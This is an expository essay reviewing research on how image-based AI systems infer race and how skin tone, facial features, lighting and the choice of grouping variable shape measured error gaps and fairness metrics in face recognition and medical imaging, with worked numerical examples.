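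*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million tissue slides from 25 organs, all stained and scanned centrally by one New York health system. Models predicted race from the slides with a modest average AUC of 0.66, ranging from 0.53 for the pancreas to 0.79 for skin. When the researchers balanced the racial groups and trained on patients with similar diagnoses, the AUC for skin was still 0.73. Pigment in the outer layer of the skin is the obvious candidate, so the slides may show a feature that observers can also see from outside. But doctors may also take samples from different parts of the body, or for different reasons, in different racial groups.

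### Race inferred from age, sex and illness

Third, a network may detect something unrelated to race in itself that happens to be more common in one group of patients. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, found that heart ultrasound predicted race poorly, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.72 at one hospital even with four views combined. When they balanced the proportions of men and women in each racial group, the AUC for identifying White patients from one view was 0.57. As they made the White group more male and the other group more female, it rose towards 0.84, the network's AUC for identifying sex. The network could predict race by recognising sex because the two were correlated in the sample.

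Medical history alone gave an AUC of 0.62 in the same data. *Bias in vital signs* (2025) reports that software distinguished Black from White patients without images, using only vital signs (routine measurements such as heart rate), with an AUC of 0.74. The AUC was 0.78 in patients matched exactly for age.

Duffy and colleagues worry that people will take accurate race prediction as proof that races are distinct biological groups. The same concern applies to the anatomical findings. A difference in average anatomy between two samples may come from illness, diet, work or access to medical care, and a network can use that difference even if racial categories don't follow biological boundaries.

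None of these explanations covers every kind of scan. The brain and heart MRI results point mainly to differences in the body, and the heart ultrasound results mostly to the mix of patients. Chest X-rays are the hardest to explain. Settings clearly contribute, but the known confounders that Gichoya and colleagues tested predict race far less well than the image does.

### Information a model has but may not use

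Gichoya and colleagues suggested that diagnostic models appear to use their ability to recognise race, producing different results for different groups. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested this on 230,697 chest X-rays. They found that a simple classifier could distinguish Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83, using embeddings from six networks that had not been trained on these X-rays. They then removed the part of each embedding that a linear formula could use to predict race, and retrained the disease classifiers.

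Removing the signal for race from the embeddings lowered the AUC for diagnosis by an average of 0.0015. Removing the signal for heart failure in the same way lowered it by 0.018, although race was easier to detect in the embeddings. The removal was incomplete, since a more flexible network could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91. But race also ranked near the bottom of five attributes in its effect on diagnosis when the researchers used a nonlinear method of removal. Diagnostic accuracy still differed between racial groups, by an average AUC of 0.069, so a gap in an audit does not prove that the model relied on race.

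### Backgrounds and style in ordinary photographs

A model trained on photographs of faces may use more than the visible phenotype in them, because any visible detail that correlates with the labels can reduce its errors during training, whether or not that detail belongs to the person.

Suppose a classifier, judging from the face alone, would consider the labels White and Latino equally likely for a photograph. The photograph's background is of a kind that appears in 10% of the training pictures labelled White and 30% of those labelled Latino. If the background is otherwise unrelated to the face, this 3-to-1 ratio raises the classifier's estimate for Latino from 50% to 75%. With the same face in front of a plain wall, the estimate would have stayed near 50%. In a new collection where the background has no connection with race, the adjustment would only add errors.

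Khan and Fu expected clothes and backgrounds to average out as noise during training, which is reasonable when these features are unrelated to the labels. But datasets often draw images of different groups from different sources. A dataset might take most of its Black faces from sports photographs and most of its White faces from studio portraits. The classifier could then learn the lighting, sharpness or camera processing typical of each source. Cropping tightly to the face would remove the stadium but not these differences. Clothes affect human observers too, through associations they learned in society, but a model can pick up accidental patterns from how someone assembled the data.

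An auditor could adapt Lee and colleagues' heart experiment to test for this. They would blur the face and see how well the model still predicted race, then keep the face and replace the background. If the prediction changed with the background, the race classifier would be measuring more than phenotype, even though its only input was an image. It would then be wrong to treat observed race as phenotype for that model, just as it is for an annotator whom a uniform or haircut can sway.

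### Names, writing and speech

Some systems receive more than an image. A hiring system may have a photograph and an application form, and a video system may have a face and a voice. These add the cues on which interaction-based observed race depends, such as surname, language and accent. The earlier formula for the race that an observer records then needs another term:

*O* = *g*(*P*, *C*, *I*, *S*),

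where *I* stands for these cues. In an image-only system *I* is normally empty, and the merger claim depends on that. With sound, a system could do what the neighbour in the elevator did on hearing Spanish, and change its classification of someone whose face had stayed the same.

Text can also state a person's race outright. *Through a Glass Darkly* (2025) examined AI-generated descriptions and pictures of patients with several diseases. The written descriptions identified race or ethnicity unambiguously, but the researchers had to judge the pictures by eye, and their agreement with one another was only fair.

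Many vision-language models can read text in images, so a photograph of someone wearing a name badge or a sports shirt can give the model a surname even if the user supplies only the picture. The merger claim therefore covers systems that receive only images and either cannot read writing in them or have it removed first. For any other system, an auditor can keep the photograph the same and change only the name. If the output changes, neither phenotype nor appearance-based observed race can be the reason.

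## Experiments that separate race from skin tone and facial features

If observed race and phenotype were one dimension for an image system, they would explain the system's errors equally well. Researchers have tested this since 2018, mostly by comparing skin tone with self-reported race. Observers nearly always agree with the self-reports of Black and White Americans, who make up much of the data, so the results are also evidence about observed race.

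These experiments are difficult mainly because skin tone, facial features and race tend to vary together. Some researchers measure several of these and estimate how much each contributes. Others compare people of the same race, or edit only the skin in a picture of a face.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered in 2017 for labeling faces female or male. The test set contained official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's Fitzpatrick skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker, so that an error of one type would usually leave a person in the same group.

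"Gender Shades" grouped faces by skin type instead of race because people in the same racial category can look very different, and the categories change between countries and over time. Another reason was that default camera settings suit lighter skin, which could make darker faces harder for software to analyse.

| Share misclassified | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
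| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the test but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Dark skin alone cannot explain this pattern, since Face++ did as well on darker men as on lighter men.

The test set also could not separate skin tone from race. Buolamwini and Gebru deliberately chose countries at opposite ends of the skin colour range. About 97% of the darker-skinned politicians came from the African parliaments and 87% of the lighter-skinned ones from the European parliaments, so grouping people by continent would probably have produced similar gaps.

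The South African portraits made it possible to partly test whether poor image quality caused the errors, because they were good-quality pictures of people with a wide range of skin tones. Microsoft's program misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned women in them and nobody else, so poor image quality is unlikely to be the main cause. But the lighter group included only about 27 women, who may also have differed from the darker-skinned women in facial features and hair. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that dark skin might not be the whole cause, because it could be correlated with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data.

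American collections with only two racial groups have the same problem. In *Generalizability and Application of the Skin Reflectance Estimate Based on Dichromatic Separation*, Drahos, Plesh and colleagues (2023) trained a network to remove information about race from face embeddings, using only the Black and White people in MORPH, a large collection of mugshot-style photographs. They then repeated the training without race labels, dividing the pictures into a lighter and a darker half instead. The two versions lost similar amounts of recognition accuracy. Drahos and colleagues warn that skin tone is not an exact replacement for race, and their success with it probably depends on having excluded other racial groups.

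The error rates in *Gender Shades* are out of date. Gbekevi (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Gender Misclassification on Face Recognition Accuracy*, describes a later test in which improved versions of the three programs misclassified between 1.5% and 17% of the darker-skinned women. When Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) retested Microsoft's program in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, it misclassified about 4% of these women. The researchers suspected that companies had by then trained their programs on the *Gender Shades* portraits. Their own classifier, which had not been trained on those portraits, still misclassified about 20% of the darker-skinned women.

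*Gender Shades* tested gender classifiers, which don't try to identify anyone, although much of the press coverage described it as a study of face recognition. Qiu and colleagues found that a recognition system was less likely to confuse two people when a gender classifier had misclassified one of them, so the *Gender Shades* results can't show which groups suffer more false matches.

### Changing the skin and keeping the face

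Editing the skin colour in a photograph tests more directly whether skin colour causes an error, because the person's features stay the same. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) lightened or darkened the skin in portraits from the *Gender Shades* test set and ran gender classifiers on the results.

The classifier's score changed by no more than 0.1 for 86.6% of the darker-skinned women when their skin was lightened, and for 96.3% of the lighter-skinned women when theirs was darkened. A simple lightness shift caused no new misclassifications among the 296 lighter-skinned women, while a method that produced more realistic colours caused two. The gap persisted when Muthukumar and colleagues cropped out the hair, so hair length did not explain it either.

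They then used software to find the parts of a picture that most affect a classifier's decision. It highlighted the lips, eyes and cheeks, and the classifier treated lip and eye make-up as strong evidence that a face was female. These results suggest a cause but don't prove it, since nobody changed the shape of the lips or cheeks to test whether the classifier's decision would change.

*Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, 2019) presents its result as only initial evidence that skin type alone does not drive the unequal accuracy. That caution is justified, because the scores of about one in seven of the darker-skinned women moved by more than 0.1, which can change the answer for a face near the classifier's threshold. The experiment also edited skin colour only after the photos were taken. If a camera underexposes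 a dark face and loses detail around the eyes, lightening the photo will not restore it. The experiment shows that skin colour mostly had little effect on the classifiers in well-lit official portraits, but it provides little evidence about how skin colour affects the way a camera captures a face.

The result also does not hold for every classifier. When Thong and colleagues used an image generator to make unsmiling people's skin redder, Microsoft's smile detector made more mistakes on them. Image generators are promising for this kind of experiment because a researcher could also change a nose or an eyelid while keeping the skin the same. But a generator learns from photographs in which features occur together, so changing one may also change others.

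### Skin tone and the camera

The best evidence that skin tone matters comes from tests in which people stood in front of real cameras. *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) analysed a 2018 trial run by the US Department of Homeland Security, in which eleven commercial systems photographed 363 volunteers in a controlled setting. The same commercial matching program then scored how similar all the pictures were to other pictures of the same person, so any difference between the systems had to come from how they took the pictures.

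The researchers estimated how much light each volunteer's skin reflected from separate photographs taken against a grey background. They then compared how well skin reflectance and self-reported race, gender, age, height and glasses explained the results. Reflectance had the strongest effect. People with darker skin took longer to photograph and had lower same-person scores, and reflectance predicted both better than race did.

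But the size of the effect depended on the camera system, and it was almost negligible for the most accurate of the eleven. One of the researchers, Yevgeniy Sirotin, told ID Tech Wire that the cause is basically physical, because less reflective skin sends less light to the camera. A government follow-up with data up to 2021 found much the same pattern, according to Biometric Update. A lower score causes a false non-match only if it falls below the operator's threshold, so the 2019 results show a greater risk of failed matches but not how many occurred.

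The same laboratory has since counted failures at an earlier step, when a system looks for a face in the picture. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, tested two traveller-processing kiosks that were already in limited use. One kiosk failed to get a usable picture of 2 of the 624 volunteers, and the second failed with 44. The second kiosk failed with 9.4% of Black volunteers and 4.0% of White volunteers.

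To find the cause, the researchers ran three face detectors on pictures from the better kiosk and on posed portraits of the same people. The worse kiosk used a detector from OpenCV, a free software library whose Python version people download more than half a million times a day. This detector looks for simple patterns of light and dark, such as eyes darker than the cheeks below them.

| Face detector | Faces missed in posed portraits | Faces missed in kiosk pictures |
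|---|---|---|
| OpenCV, older method | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib, older method | 0.00% | 4.02% |
| Neural network | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The researchers had measured skin lightness at both temples with a colormeter, which avoids the problem of poor skin tone data making race look like the cause. They considered seven explanations for the missed faces: race, age, sex, height, skin lightness, glasses and head coverings. Their model for the OpenCV detector kept only three of them:

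ln(π / (1 − π)) = −4.00 − 1.00 *z* + 1.46 *h* + 2.00 *g*.

Here π is the probability that the detector misses a face, and *z* is the person's skin lightness in standard deviations from the average. The variable *h* is 1 if the person wears a head covering and 0 otherwise, and *g* is the same for glasses. For someone of average lightness with neither, the probability of a miss is 1.8%. It is about 24% for the darkest volunteer, who was 2.87 standard deviations below the average, and 0.3% for the lightest.

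Race was left out of the model because it explained too little once lightness was known. The rule for making this decision was the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = *k* ln(*n*) − 2 ln(*L*),

where *k* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, *n* is the number of people and *L* measures how well the model fits. A lower value is better. Race had three categories (Black, White and other), so including it meant estimating two quantities, and it had to improve the fit twice as much as lightness did to be worth keeping. A small effect of race could have gone undetected, especially as the detector missed only about 52 faces. The figure of 24% is also uncertain, with a standard error of 8 percentage points.

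Cook and colleagues did not measure noses, lips or eyes, so their model separates skin lightness from race but not from facial features. The posed portraits provide some of the missing evidence. They showed the same people with the same features, yet the OpenCV detector missed almost nobody. Part of the improvement came from the volunteers taking off their glasses and head coverings. Dark skin therefore seems to cause failures in combination with poor lighting and an old detector. The neural network that missed nobody had been freely available since at least 2018, so the kiosk's makers could have avoided this part of the problem.

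### Skin tone and false matches

*Issues Related to Face Recognition Accuracy Varying Based on Race* (Krishnapriya, Albiero and colleagues, 2020) compared photographs of African American and White people in the MORPH dataset. With the same threshold for everyone, African Americans had more false matches and White people had more false non-matches.

For example, suppose that in one group, different-person pairs have an average similarity of 0.10 and same-person pairs 0.70, and that in a second group both averages are 0.05 higher. In both groups, the scores for each kind of pair follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold is 0.45. The first group then has one false match in about 4,300 different-person comparisons, and the second has one in about 740. But the false non-match rate is 0.6% in the first group and 0.1% in the second. The system separates the two kinds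 of pair equally well in both groups, and the error rates differ because scores are higher in the second.

The researchers tested whether dark skin raises the scores of different-person pairs by looking only at African American men. They took pairs of different men who scored just above a threshold that only 1 in 10,000 such pairs would pass, and compared them with pairs from the middle of the score range. If dark skin caused false matches, the high-scoring pairs should have contained more men with dark skin.

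They did not, with either of two recognition systems. In both sets of pairs, raters most often chose Fitzpatrick type V, then IV, VI and III. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Pangelinan et al., 2023) reviews this work and a follow-up that corrected the pictures' colours, used six raters and added an automatic measure based on the typology angle. The follow-up produced the same result. The review comes from the same research groups as the original experiments, so it is not independent.

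The design holds recorded race and gender constant, but it also limits the range of skin tones, since almost none of the men had type I or II skin. Raters also often disagreed about these pictures, which makes a real difference harder to detect. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect of darker skin among African American men, but weaker evidence about effects across the full range of human skin colour.

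Skin tone did matter in another way. Krishnapriya and colleagues note in their later paper on skin tone ratings that pairs of men with the same skin tone were more common among the high-scoring pairs. A recognition system seems to use similar skin tone as one sign that two pictures show the same person. If so, it would also score two light-skinned men as more alike than a light-skinned man and a dark-skinned man.

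Pangelinan and colleagues cite work by Howard and others in which African American men under 40 had more false matches than White men of the same age, but those aged 40 or over had fewer. Something besides race and skin tone must contribute, because neither explains why the difference reverses with age.

### Why the results are compatible

Cook and colleagues (2019) found that dark skin lowers performance, while Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) found no clear evidence that it does. The results are compatible because the studies measured different errors. The first looked at how well a system captures someone's face and matches it to another picture of that person, and the second looked at why a system confuses two people.

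Lighting explains why skin tone would affect the similarity scores for pictures of the same person but not for pictures of different people. If a camera records too little detail in a dark face, two pictures of that person will look less alike, which lowers their score. The lost detail doesn't necessarily make the person look more like someone else.

The one remaining disagreement is that White people had more false non-matches in MORPH, whereas the camera tests would suggest fewer. Picture quality probably explains this. Pangelinan and colleagues report that in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), White people had more false non-matches in mugshot-quality pictures, but African Americans had more in lower-quality ones. The MORPH photographs had controlled lighting, so the problem found in the camera tests had little chance to occur.

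An earlier experiment supports this. In *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2019) found that the quality of MORPH pictures differed between African American and White people. Keeping only the pictures that met the international standard for passport photographs improved accuracy, mainly because fewer pairs of pictures of the same person had very low scores. Quality did not explain the differences between the two groups' scores. Better photographs can therefore reduce failed matches without removing the gap in false matches.

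### Eyelids, noses, lips and hair

If skin tone does not explain false matches, other facial features might. In *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes*, Yucer, Tektas and colleagues (2021) labelled people in two collections of face photographs by six features: skin type, eyelid, nose, lips, hair type and hair colour. Their scheme, based on Feliciano's, divides these features into 21 categories.

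The main test used a collection called RFW. For most categories, the researchers randomly drew 20,000 same-person pairs and 20,000 different-person pairs from people who shared that feature. They kept the 3,000 same-person pairs that the system scored as least alike and the 3,000 different-person pairs it scored as most alike. This selection makes the accuracy figures much lower than they would be in ordinary use.

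The accuracy of a network trained on a racially unbalanced dataset ranged from 88.3% for people with monolids (upper eyelids without a crease) to 97.0% for people with blonde hair. Accuracy was 90.7% for people with wide noses, compared with 92.9% for narrow noses, and 90.0% for people with full lips, compared with 91.9% for small lips. Skin tone had no consistent effect. Accuracy for people with the darkest skin, type VI, was 93.8%, higher than for types III, IV and V.

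These comparisons don't isolate a feature, because people with monolids also tend to have black, straight hair and to differ from other people in ways that no one labelled. Yucer and colleagues partly dealt with this by dividing people into groups that shared a combination of features. Their results allow a closer comparison for people with medium skin and straight hair:

| Nose and lips | Accuracy without monolids | Accuracy with monolids |
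|---|---|---|
| Narrow nose, small lips | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Wide nose, small lips | 94.9% | 91.9% |
| Narrow nose, full lips | 95.3% | 91.8% |
| Wide nose, full lips | 95.0% | 91.6% |

Accuracy was three to five percentage points lower for people with monolids in every row of the table. The nose and lips made much less difference, at most about 1.5 points. Yucer and colleagues write that accuracy was always lower for groups with a wide nose or full lips than for otherwise similar groups, but their figures include exceptions. For example, among people with monolids and small lips, accuracy was slightly higher for those with a wide nose.

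The results for dark skin are inconsistent. Seven pairs of groups differed only in having medium or dark skin. The darker group did worse in five pairs and better in the two that involved the largest dark-skinned groups. When Yucer and colleagues looked at false matches separately, pairings that involved dark skin or monolids had higher false match rates. They did not hold the other features constant in that test, so it can't show that dark skin caused the higher rates.

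The differences persisted in a second network, trained on equal numbers of African, Asian, Indian and White people. Its accuracy was 89.7% for people with monolids and 93.8% for everyone else. The spread across categories was somewhat smaller than with the first network, but the two networks also had different designs, so the balanced training data may not be the only cause.

The labels are a weakness of the study. One annotator labelled all 11,654 people in 12 days, spending 10 to 20 seconds on each, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have agreed. Yucer and colleagues describe this person as experienced in the physical differences among races. Someone with that experience could easily let an impression of a person's race influence how they label the nose or skin. Cook and colleagues found this kind of bias when they compared raters' skin-tone judgments with colormeter readings.

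Yucer and colleagues also argue that their method reveals bias that racial groups hide, because accuracy varied more between their groups than between four racial groups. Some of that extra variation must be chance. They compared 43 combinations of features, and the smallest made up only 0.27% of the collection, which is about 30 people. If a system's true accuracy is 90% and the test amounts to one independent trial for each of 30 people, the standard deviation from chance alone is

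√(0.9 × 0.1 / 30) ≈ 0.055,

or 5.5 percentage points. The standard deviation across all 43 groups was 5.1 points. The smallest groups had more than 30 pairs, but the same few people appear in many of them, so the extra pairs add less information than their number suggests. The groups in the table above are larger, and the difference between eyelid types appears in all four rows, so it is unlikely to be only chance.

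This may not apply to every task. Using the other collection, Yucer and colleagues tested how well a system could pick each person out of a fixed list. Accuracy was at least 95% for every category except type I skin, where it was 92.9%. Blonde hair had the highest accuracy in the first test but was near the bottom in this one.

### Which features matter for which error

Skin lightness matters most when a system has to find and photograph a face. Better pictures or a newer detector can remove most or all of the effect, so dark skin does not make it inevitable.

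Hair affects false non-matches, as do lighting and picture quality. The evidence on hair comes from comparisons of women and men. Pangelinan and colleagues describe an experiment in which the face filled 25% to 45% of the picture for most women in MORPH and 45% to 70% for most men, partly because women's hair more often covered the ears and cheeks. When the researchers chose pictures with equal areas of the face visible, Black and White women no longer had more false non-matches than men. Sirotin (2021) reports that in the 2018 camera trial, men had higher same-person scores than women when the pictures came from different days, but not when they came from the same day. A change of hairstyle or make-up between visits would explain this. Hairstyles also differ between racial groups, so they could contribute to racial gaps even though they are not part of inherited phenotype.

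Errors in gender classification seem to depend more on the lips, eyes, cheeks and make-up than on skin colour, at least in well-lit portraits. This finding is less certain than the face detection result, because the researchers changed skin colour but not face shape.

False matches depend on how similar the system scores two people's faces. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's report on its ongoing face recognition tests, attributes them mainly to anatomical similarity and notes that they occur even in perfect pictures. They therefore also depend on who is in the database. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) point out that if most people on a wanted list are men, a search is more likely to misidentify a man who isn't on the list than a woman who isn't. The same reasoning would apply to any other feature that raises the similarity scores between faces.

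Researchers have not settled which features those are. Monolids, or something that goes with them, are the strongest candidate in Yucer and colleagues' results, but the study's accuracy figures combine false matches with false non-matches. The overall size and proportions of the face look less promising. Pangelinan and colleagues matched women and men on the variation in face height and on the ratio of width to height, and pairs of different women still had higher similarity scores than pairs of different men. A similar experiment for race, rather than gender, would need to match people on finer details such as the eyelids, nose and lips.

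## How the grouping variable changes a fairness metric

Auditors usually choose a grouping variable, compare the groups' error rates and report the difference as a fairness metric. They seldom know in advance which feature causes the system's errors, but the size of the difference depends partly on how closely the groups correspond to that feature.

### Demographic parity, equalised odds and error gaps

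Let *Ŷ* = 1 when a system gives a positive answer, such as "match", and *Y* = 1 when a positive answer would be correct. *G* is the person's group. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive answers in every group:

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = a) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = b).

Demographic parity compares acceptance rates across groups, regardless of whether the decisions are correct. If impostors make a tenth of the attempts in one group and none in another, a system that never makes a mistake fails the test because it accepts 90% of attempts in the first group and 100% in the second.

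Equalised odds, as Hanna and colleagues define it, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = y, *G* = a) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = y, *G* = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

In face recognition, equalized odds requires equal false match rates and equal false non-match rates across groups. Equal opportunity, a weaker standard, requires only one of the two.

Real systems rarely meet these conditions exactly, so auditors measure how far they fall short. They may subtract one group's error rate from another's (the gap) or divide one by the other (the ratio). For more than two groups, *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) subtracts the lowest rate from the highest. The result is the same whichever group does worse, which illustrates Hanna and colleagues' objection that group fairness criteria treat groups with very different histories as interchangeable.

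Every one of these formulas contains *G*. Until the auditor has assigned people to groups, there is no rate to compare.

### One system, three gaps

Suppose an auditor tests a face recognition system on 1,000 people who classify themselves as Black and 1,000 who classify themselves as White. In this sample, 80% of the Black people and 5% of the White people have dark skin. Each person tries once to match their own photograph. The system fails for 4% of people with dark skin and 1% of people with light skin, and nothing else affects the failure rate.

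Grouped by phenotype, the gap is 3 percentage points. Grouped by self-classified race, the false non-match rates are

Black: 0.80 × 4% + 0.20 × 1% = 3.40%

White: 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.15%,

so the gap is 2.25 points, a quarter smaller, although the system, the people and the failures are the same.

The general rule takes two lines to derive. Let *d* and *l* be the error rates for dark and light skin, and *s* the share of a group's members who have dark skin. The group's error rate is *sd* + (1 − *s*)*l*, which is the same as *l* + *s*(*d* − *l*). Subtracting one group's rate from the other's removes the first *l* and leaves

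measured gap = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) × (*d* − *l*).

The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the groups' shares of dark-skinned people, here 3 × (0.80 − 0.05). Two shares can't differ by more than 1, so under these assumptions, grouping by something other than the cause can shrink the gap but can't enlarge it. If the groups have equal shares of dark-skinned people, the measured gap disappears.

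Now suppose observers label 95% of the dark-skinned people and 10% of the light-skinned people in the photographs as Black, and everyone else as White. The test includes 850 dark-skinned and 1,150 light-skinned people, so the observed-Black group has about 808 dark-skinned and 115 light-skinned members. Dark-skinned people make up 87.5% of that group and 3.9% of the observed-White group. The difference between these shares is 0.836, and the gap is about 2.5 points.

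| Grouping variable | Higher rate | Lower rate | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenotype | 4.00% | 1.00% | 3.00 | 4.0 |
| Observed race | 3.63% | 1.12% | 2.51 | 3.2 |
| Self-classified race | 3.40% | 1.15% | 2.25 | 3.0 |

Grouping people by observed race gives a figure closer to the true gap than grouping them by self-classified race, because these observers judged race by skin colour. Observers who relied on other features would produce a different figure.

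The averages also hide differences within each group. The Black group's failure rate is 3.4%, but its 800 dark-skinned members have a 4% chance of failure and the other 200 have a 1% chance. On average, the dark-skinned members account for 32 of the group's 34 failures. The 50 dark-skinned White people also have a 4% failure rate, but they are even easier to overlook because they account for only two failures in a group whose reported rate is 1.15%.

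### When the errors follow observed race

Treating phenotype as the right variable, and race as a blurred version of it, assumes that skin tone causes the failures. Suppose instead that staff take reference photographs less carefully when they see the person as Black, and that the failure rate is therefore 3% for people whom observers call Black and 1% for everyone else, regardless of skin tone.

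The same rule applies with the roles reversed. The true gap is now 2 points, and observers call 95% of dark-skinned people Black, compared with 10% of light-skinned people. Grouping by phenotype gives rates of 2.9% and 1.2%, a gap of 1.7 points. Grouping by self-classified race understates the gap further, at about 1.3 points, because in this example it is linked to observed race only through skin tone.

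So no single variable is always the sensitive one. The choice of variable can also change which of two systems looks fairer. If the careless photography produced a failure rate of 3.8% instead of 3%, the second system's gap would be 2.8 points by observed race and 2.4 by phenotype. The first system, whose errors follow skin tone, has gaps of 2.5 and 3.0. An auditor would then prefer the first system when grouping people by observed race and the second when grouping them by phenotype.

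An auditor also can't identify the cause of a gap from a single measurement. A gap of 1.7 points between skin-tone groups could mean that skin tone changes the failure rate by 1.7 points, or that observed race changes it by 2 points. An auditor with both variables could distinguish these explanations by checking whether failure rates still differ by skin tone among people whom observers place in the same race.

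False matches need separate treatment because they involve two people. Recognition systems seem to give higher similarity scores to people with the same skin tone. Suppose a system falsely matches 10 in 10,000 pairs of people who share a skin tone, whether dark or light, and 2 in 10,000 pairs who don't. If the auditor compares dark-skinned people with each other and light-skinned people with each other, both groups have a rate of 10 in 10,000, so there is no gap. But if the auditor pairs people at random within each self-classified race, 68% of the Black pairs share a skin tone, compared with 90.5% of the White pairs. The rates become 7.4 and 9.2 in 10,000, and White people appear to have more false matches. The racial grouping produces this gap because the Black group is more varied in skin tone.

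### How race takes over the effect of skin tone

An auditor who has data on both race and skin tone will often put them in a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant. This works if both are measured well, but if skin tone is measured poorly, the estimated effect of race will include much of the effect of skin tone.

In the original example, only skin tone matters. But suppose a program reads skin tone from the photographs and gets 20% of the people in each skin category wrong, at random. The auditor would then see these false non-match rates:

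| | Recorded as dark | Recorded as light |
|---|---|---|
| Self-classified Black | 3.8% (680 people) | 2.5% (320 people) |
| Self-classified White | 1.5% (230 people) | 1.0% (770 people) |

In both columns, Black people have a higher failure rate than White people with the same recorded skin tone, although race itself has no effect. This happens because the program records some skin tones incorrectly, so race still helps predict a person's actual skin tone. Half of the Black people recorded as light actually have dark skin, compared with about 1% of the White people recorded as light.

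In effect, the regression first compares people of the same race to find how much higher the failure rate is for those recorded as dark than for those recorded as light. The increase is 1.32 points among Black people and 0.48 among White people, with a weighted average of 0.95. The regression then calculates how much of the 2.25-point gap between the races this increase can explain. The program recorded 68% of the Black people and 23% of the White people as dark, a difference of 0.45, so recorded skin tone explains 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.43 points. The regression assigns the other 1.82 points to race, which has no true effect, and estimates the effect of skin tone at 0.95 points when the true effect is 3.

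In symbols, let β be the true effect of skin tone, Δ*D* the difference between the races in the actual share of dark-skinned people, and Δ*M* the difference in the recorded share. Then

effect credited to skin tone = λβ

effect credited to race = β(Δ*D* − λΔ*M*).

The factor λ shows how much actual darkness changes, within a race, when recorded darkness changes. With perfect measurement, λ is 1 and Δ*M* equals Δ*D*, so the regression attributes nothing to race. In the example, λ is only 0.32, although the program classifies 80% of people correctly. Skin tone varies less within a race than across the whole sample, so errors make up a larger share of the within-race variation that the regression uses. Of the 230 White people recorded as dark, 190 have light skin.

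Howard and colleagues' simulation, which used skin readings from loosely controlled photographs, gave wrong estimates for this reason. A larger sample would make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

### When software assigns the groups

Many auditors have no self-reports and use a classifier such as FairFace to sort people by race. Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis*, worked out what this does to the measured rates. For any number of groups, the rate in the group that the software labels *g* is

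*m*g = Σₐ πₐ *c*ₐg *p*ₐ / Σₐ πₐ *c*ₐg,

where πₐ is the share of people who truly belong to group *a*, *c*ₐg is the chance that the software labels such a person *g*, and *p*ₐ is their true error rate. Each measured rate is therefore a mixture of the true rates, just as the Black group's 3.4% was a mixture of 4% and 1%.

FairFace's classifier is reportedly 88% accurate on a collection with four ethnic categories. In a simpler case with two equal groups and 12% of each mislabelled, the measured gap would be 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 of the true gap. A 3-point gap would shrink to 2.28 points, about as much as it did when self-classified race was used as a proxy for skin tone. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues point out that a classifier that guessed at random would itself pass a fairness test, because it would be equally inaccurate for everyone. But if an auditor used it to form groups, every system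 would appear to have no gap.

An auditor who knows how often the software makes each kind of mistake can correct the measured gap. With two groups, the auditor divides it by the difference between their shares of dark-skinned people, so 2.25 / 0.75 recovers the 3 points. The division also multiplies random error. If dark-skinned people made up 40% of one group and 30% of the other, the auditor would divide by 0.1. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone gives the measured gap a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the corrected gap would have a standard error of about 6 points, too large for an estimate of 3 points to be useful.

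Both the formula and the correction assume that, among people who truly belong to the same group, the label is unrelated to the system's errors. Photographs can easily break this assumption, because bad lighting can cause both a failed match and a wrong group label. Suppose 50 of the 850 dark-skinned people in the example stand in dim light and fail 36% of the time, while the other 800 fail 2% of the time. The overall rate for dark skin is still 4%. A program labels half of those in dim light as light-skinned and makes no other mistakes, so it mislabels 25 people out of 2,000. The earlier rule gives a gap of 2.94 points, but the measured gap is 1.3, because those 25 people account for 9 failures that are now counted in the light-skinned group.

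Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues also check whether a classifier gives the same label to different photographs of one person. Consistency matters particularly for false non-matches, in which a face recognition system fails to match two photographs of the same person. If the classifier labels one photograph of a woman Latino and the other White, the auditor has no obvious group in which to count the failure.

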